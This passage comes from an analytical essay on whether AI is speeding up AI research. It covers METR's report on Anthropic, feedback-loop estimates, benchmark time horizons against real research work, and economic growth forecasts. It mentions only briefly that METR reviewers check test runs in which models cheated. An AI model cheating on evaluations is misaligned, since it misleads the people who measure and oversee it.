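The unreleased models affect the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these newer models between July and October. Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen Mythos as a single jump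 on an otherwise steady trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which implies that software progress sped up by more than the headline 1.9-fold. Across the industry, training compute has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency perhaps threefold. If Anthropic's earlier progress followed those averages, and compute and software contributed equally to the index, software would have to improve about three times as fast as before to produce the acceleration with no change in compute growth.

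METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain and covers only the current pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year's progress.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet contribute much on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and an individual's speed is different from the company's.

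METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it says it is not confident in this assessment, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detail. The finding also doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because METR ruled out only an increase in the growth rate of training compute.

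Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

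The report still deserves considerable weight, although the measured acceleration is much better supported than the explanation for it. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, and according to thezvi its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed that conclusion shortly before selling shares to the public.

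### Other explanations for the acceleration

Naam argues that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can copy what others have discovered and fix obvious weaknesses, so it may improve unusually fast for a while without help from AI. METR lists a related limitation of its analysis, which is that Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

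OpenAI's smaller increase on a similar measure fits the catch-up explanation, because AI assistance ought to help both companies. It could also mean that Anthropic uses AI better or has better models for research. Catching up can't explain a fast pace for long after a company reaches the front, so another year of data from Anthropic would be a fairly good test.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise rising spending and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. More spending could produce faster progress without any feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, which gave them more money for compute. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because a company can also spend more on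 experiments, data, staff and AI assistants. METR saw records of several of these, but the public cannot tell how much each contributed.

If ideas are getting harder to find, a faster pace is also hard to sustain. Suppose r is 1 (with both b and k equal to 1), research input triples every year, and AI then doubles research input once. Progress doubles immediately, but a year later it is only 1.2 times its old pace, because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner. To keep progress at double the old pace, research input would have to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold. METR's result can therefore persist only if research input keeps growing much faster than before, whether from better AI or from more money.

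A single technical advance can also speed up AI progress, without AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models explain METR's finding less well, because companies were already selling them during METR's comparison period.

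### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Whether it happens depends on how strongly one improvement in AI leads to the next, which they calculate by multiplying three numbers:

1. How much software improves when research input grows. This is r, which they set at 1.
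2. How much research input grows when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software improves. They estimate this at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of software efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Nobody has measured the second number well, so the economists calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive with the same people and chips.

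The economists then compare this threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly found any benefit to engineers, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very probably too high.

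The economists published this in September 2026, before METR's findings about Anthropic, but the two results are compatible. On the economists' figures, the loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs to sustain itself. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for an eventual total of 2.5%. So the loop might still more than double the pace of progress for as long as the supply of people and chips kept growing. It could therefore produce about the twofold acceleration that METR reported.

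The conclusion that the loop is too weak assumes that r is 1, and a different value could reverse it. If software efficiency has instead been growing tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to 19%. The published estimates of r are too far apart to settle whether the loop is strong enough.

As the economists stress, the benefit of each point is probably also rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current benefit. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles about every five points. Taken literally, the polls would therefore put Anthropic above the threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5. But METR gave those polls very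 little weight, and they cover only people's work, while total research input also includes compute.

If AI does begin to accelerate AI research, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits it. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one step but could not improve the other, total efficiency would double and then stop rising. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

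Like Narayanan, the economists expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the answer. METR's index is also biased towards tasks that are easy to verify. A self-improvement loop confined to such tasks could raise scores very quickly with little effect on messier work, unless it also produced methods that helped AI learn other things.

### The measurement that would decide it

Another year of benchmark scores from a growing company would leave much of this question unresolved, because more people, money and chips would also have contributed to the scores. The important measurement is how much research improves when a company changes only the AI.

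A company could run an experiment to measure how much better models speed up research without more chips. It would give comparable research teams equal numbers of people and chips, then randomly assign each team an older or a newer model. After several months, it would test each team's improvements on a nearly full-sized training run and compare how much less compute each needed to reach the same performance. The tests would have to include work the teams had not been trying to optimise. By also varying the number of chips each team received, the company could estimate the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could only infer from prices.

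Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar randomized experiment with labour and compute, though they acknowledge it would be expensive. Replacing some of the human labour with AI labour would make it cheaper. A company could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although their answers might be no more reliable than other survey answers. At a minimum, companies could publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing. Outsiders could then estimate r with far less guesswork.

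If r is close to 1 and each new model raises research output by more than 15% per index point on the same chips, the short-timelines view is right about the loop. If most of the gain disappears when the chips are held constant, AI may keep speeding up research, but only as fast as companies can buy more chips.

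## Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

Much of the evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. This evidence supports short timelines only if models that do well on tests also do well at real work. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to connect the two, expresses a test result in hours of human labour.

### How METR measures a time horizon

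Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones, then gave the tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the answer.

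METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, it paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt fails if the person gives up, answers wrongly or runs out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

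A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), which can be far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On the curve through those two points, the 95% horizon is about two minutes.

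In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to be similar to those at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other. Even if that's right, an employer who needs 99% reliability still has to wait much longer than the 50% horizon suggests.

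A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may also fail some of them every time it tries. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would solve about five in eight of all the tasks given three attempts at each, compared with seven in eight if it had a 50% chance on every task.

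### Results up to November 2026

The horizon has grown enormously since 2019. These are METR's estimates for 50% success, from two versions of its task set.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
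| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours |

In METR's original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. The AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get faster, as they would on a hyperbolic curve.

The pace then increased. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her software forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

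But by then METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess how long the longest ones take people. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours. Solving one more of those five would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore labels all measurements above 16 hours with that task set unreliable.

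On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a harder set of tasks. Some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year. These results support the short-timelines view, because the old trend could have broken when METR added longer tasks, but it continued.

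The doublings in time horizon may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress through the shorter range may be weak evidence of how soon models would manage longer tasks.

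### What the test tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from them about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks never require cooperation or competition, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

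METR accepts much of the first complaint. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

One study summarised in METR's *Notes* compared results on SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. In this benchmark, models fix problems in real software projects and pass if their code survives automated tests. METR asked the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, to review solutions that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. At that rate, a model that scored 80% would have produced usable fixes for only about 40% of the problems. METR doesn't treat this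 as a fixed limit, because the models might do better with feedback or better instructions.

The ease of checking answers may also explain where AI has improved fastest. Companies can train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times and rewarding correct answers, which is simplest when a program can recognise them. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. An accurate trend on easily checked tasks can therefore be a poor guide to AI's progress in management, teaching or choosing a research project.

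### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports success rates for tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents and that the agents finished on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks differ from METR's because the researchers chose what to delegate, so the mix could change from month to month, and because the human times are estimates. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

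In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to challenge the forecasts. He calculated that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. In a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, the figure is about nine minutes.

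Naam calculated the benchmark equivalent from the relation between METR's 80% horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which about five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The result was roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its own figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its own figure. He estimated that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

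### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR compares its contractors to new employees, who don't know the project and need longer than the people who work on it every day. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, work that takes a contractor nine hours might take them only 53 minutes. The gap would then be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. But ten is the upper end of the range, and if the researchers were three times as fast, OpenAI's figure would still be eleven times too low.

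Naam's two figures also fall in the range where Fithian found that the time a task takes humans hardly affects its difficulty. If the same is true of the companies' tasks, a small error in the success rate could move the 80% point from ten minutes to 25 minutes, but could not easily move it to nine hours.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate could bias the results in either direction. They may keep easy jobs for themselves because explaining them takes longer than doing them, or they may learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those. Success rates also varied by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 72% of technical questions, 29% of assignments to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of assignments to write code for running models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%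 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

With differences this large, a single task length for all research tasks can mislead. If agents failed at 15% of even the shortest requests, perhaps because they lacked access to a system, they would need to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. The task length at which they reached 80% would be very short even if they could do most long tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove some of these cases, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

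His claim about slow growth weakens the forecasts more than the gap itself does. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as METR's latest trend, even a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months. OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table below is based on a curve of the type METR uses, fitted to the two groups of tasks. It treats them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

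| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Even so, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about reliability but that his conclusion does not extend to all progress on real work. The task length at which agents succeed half the time grew almost as fast as METR's horizon. When Narayanan's team tested agents, it similarly found that their accuracy rose far more than their reliability.

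This pattern supports the diffusion view wherever a firm wants to leave an agent unsupervised. It does less to weaken forecasts of faster AI research, because researchers can check the agent's work and discard failures. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones. By August the AI Futures Project had added coding uplift and revenue to its model because it no longer trusted horizons alone. Naam's evidence therefore weakens only one of the group's methods.

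A company could settle much of this question by drawing a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including those they never gave to AI. Its own experts would do some of the tasks while being timed. Each new model would then attempt the same tasks, and graders wouldn't know whether a colleague or a model had done the work. If the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability doubled about every four months on this fixed sample, benchmark trends would be a good guide to research work. If it kept doubling only every year and a half, forecasts based on those trends would be far too early.

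### Whether unreliable agents save time

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task that the agent has a 46% chance of doing successfully, and does the task herself if it fails. If she spends 30 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, she needs about 127 minutes on average instead of 180. The saving disappears if instructing and checking take more than 83 minutes. That can happen because work an agent reports as complete may contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains.

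METR tested directly whether AI saved time in a randomised trial using tools from early 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. At the time this was strong evidence that benchmark scores overstated AI's usefulness, but the tools have since improved so much that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

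METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up. The follow-up study's raw results probably understate it, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot. For example, if AI halved the time a developer needed for five of her ten equally long tasks, it would save 25% of her time overall. If she kept four of those five out of the study, METR would measure a saving of only 8%.

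Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of productivity. A developer working alone might finish four one-hour tasks in four hours. With four agents running in parallel, each task might take two hours, but she would finish all four in those same two hours. A trial that timed each task would show that AI had made her half as fast, although she had doubled her output per hour.

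METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing records of what coding agents did. The follow-up shifts the evidence towards the short-timelines view because its known biases make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, but it can't establish how large that benefit is.

OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents make them considerably more productive. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. Taken literally, that answer means a team of six with agents would get as much done as a team of ten without them, which is about 1.7 times as much per person. But the trade was hypothetical, and staff may be no better at judging their own speed than the people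 in METR's surveys.

### Work that a computer can't grade

Agents look much weaker when people judge the result. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement-based tasks in METR's November report. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the failures did not surprise him.

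In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. Because both the index and the tasks come from Epoch, this is unusually direct evidence that a leading benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work. However, a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save that employee time.

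The most demanding test, which Narayanan and Kapoor relied on in August, was a pair of case studies by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on whole research projects. Scientists who had already solved the problems rejected the agents' results both times. This supports the diffusion view's claim that success at well-defined tasks does not amount to the ability to do research. But the rejections don't show how much time a researcher might have saved by working with the agents.

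OpenAI's claims for its agents are limited in a similar way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. Its researchers attributed nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. In a possible sign of change, some of those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

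The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 requires this kind of judgement to improve very quickly. METR's staff found the models' designs useless in November 2026, so those models' successors would need to surpass the best human researchers about a year later. MIT FutureTech's observation that AI can master a kind of task within a few years makes such fast improvement harder to dismiss, but a few years would put the change closer to 2030. That would still be much sooner than anyone expects who thinks human judgement will protect most research jobs for decades.

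## How fast does AI spread through firms and raise output?

An AI agent that works well raises output only if firms use it and produce more as a result. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate of this gain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, by about 0.7% in total over ten years. US TFP already grows by about 1% a year, so on this estimate AI would add less in a decade than TFP normally gains in one year.

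### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu starts from a complicated model of the economy, but as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out, it reduces to one multiplication:

TFP gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Acemoglu combines two studies to estimate the share of the economy that AI will affect. The first estimated that about 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI, which means roughly that a language model, in some cases with extra software, could halve the time they take. The second, a study of computer vision, found that only about 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu then estimates the saving on those tasks from experiments in which early AI assistants cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total cost of those tasks falls by about 15%. Across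 the whole economy, the saving is 15% of 4.6%, or about 0.7%.

The table repeats the calculation with larger inputs.

| Share of the economy affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 15% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% (every exposed task) | 15% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% | 0.2 points |
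| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 points |

The share matters most because it could grow more than twentyfold from its low starting point, while the saving could grow less than sevenfold. The equation is most accurate for small changes. If costs across the whole economy fell by a quarter, as in the last row, the same resources could produce a third more, so the equation's 25% would understate the gain.

The 20% is clearly too low for later AI, because the people who rated the tasks were thinking of language models like GPT-4 answering questions in a chat window, not agents that can finish hours of work by themselves. The 27% is probably too low as well, at least in software engineering. The 23% is harder to judge because it was estimated for a different kind of AI and depends on what a firm must spend to install a system and how much work the system would replace. General-purpose models lower the installation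 cost because firms don't have to build their own, but a better model doesn't necessarily make automation worthwhile for the average firm.

Other economists have reached much higher figures from similar data. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Aghion and Bunel add that the gain will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

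Acemoglu's equation has no term for new ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for claiming to cover all of AI's effects on the economy while leaving out the most important ones. The criticism is fair, since the short-timelines view relies mainly on AI that speeds up research. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of the value of using the AI of 2023 to do existing work more cheaply.

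### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume far more powerful AI and still find slow growth. They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks without limit. For example, an architect with unlimited free drawings can't build more houses without more bricklayers. Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links, which arise when tasks complement each other, so that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

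If machines do a set of tasks without limit and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up about a third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
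|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the value used for the forecasts, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just under 20%. With an elasticity of 0.6, roughly equivalent to the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, the same formula gives an increase of 84%. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about the value of this elasticity, which economists have trouble measuring. It may be higher over decades than over years, because people have more time to find substitutes for a scarce input.

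The assumption that nothing else changes is also a strong one, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose that half of all workers do cognitive work, and that they all move to the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already there. With the same machinery and an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 48%. Accountants would need time to become good electricians, so the gain in the first years would be closer to the lower figure.

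Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a reconstruction of US growth since 1950. A firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. The two economists used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

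They then simulate the future at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in US business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

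These results are awkward for both camps. People who expect explosive growth soon after AI masters coding have to explain why unlimited software would be worth more than about 2% of GDP. Even when every machine improves as fast as computers have, explosive growth takes decades to begin, because the last weak links must go first. If machines did 95% of tasks without limit and the other 5% always needed people, output would reach about 3.6 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their work, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

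The model doesn't support simply extending 2% growth into the future either. At both speeds, growth accelerates for decades, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward even while they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. AI that was superhuman at software engineering and at nothing else would do little for growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

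*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. It quotes 13% growth in 2040 for Jones's fastest scenario, while the March draft gives nearly 10%. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

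The serious objection to Jones and Tonetti's model is about speed. They infer how hard the remaining tasks are from the order in which American firms automated tasks between 1950 and 2023. In those years, engineers mostly built a separate machine or program for each job. An AI that could learn any job done at a computer would remove many weak links (the tasks that hold back output) at about the same time, which has no historical precedent. Whether such an AI is near is part of the disagreement about capability. Their model is more informative if AI stays as it was in 2026, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

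### What economists and AI specialists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The researchers described three states that AI might reach by 2030.

- **Slow progress.** AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
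- **Moderate progress.** AI collaborates with people. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone was using AI for it. The respondents estimated the chance of each scenario and forecast average annual US GDP growth for the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050. The table shows the median growth forecasts.

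| Group | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030, all scenarios | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050, all scenarios | Growth to 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

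Economists expected growth to 2030 of 2.0% if AI progress was slow and 2.6% if it was moderate. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investor's commentary on the survey, all four groups thought moderate progress would add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The investor suspects the AI specialists of promoting their own business when they forecast faster growth. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the public also expected rapid progress to bring more growth by 2050 than economists did.

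Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists surveyed expect growth no faster than the United States has seen before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, notes that the last decade in which the country grew by more than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001. The economists' reasons for expecting so little growth included the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth to 2030 wrote mostly about scientific breakthroughs.

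In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach.

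The split applies to individual economists, but the averages for the four groups show the same pattern. The groups are within seven percentage points of one another on the chance of moderate or rapid progress, but the AI specialists' growth forecast for 2050, assuming rapid progress, is 1.5 times the economists'. The differences between groups are still smaller than the disagreements within each.

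The 0.3% is less surprising given that the economists thought rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% increases their expected growth by less than 0.2 points, but it adds more than 3.5 points for someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth. Disagreement about capability therefore has little effect on forecasts among people who agree that capability would add little to growth. This makes the result evidence about economists, and much weaker evidence about the dispute between Kokotajlo and Narayanan.

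The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts to get a sample of 121. They also displayed past growth rates prominently while people answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards those rates. The "rapid" label covers everything from AI that barely passes the threshold to superintelligence, so respondents who imagined rapid progress may have had very different systems in mind.

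### What firms report

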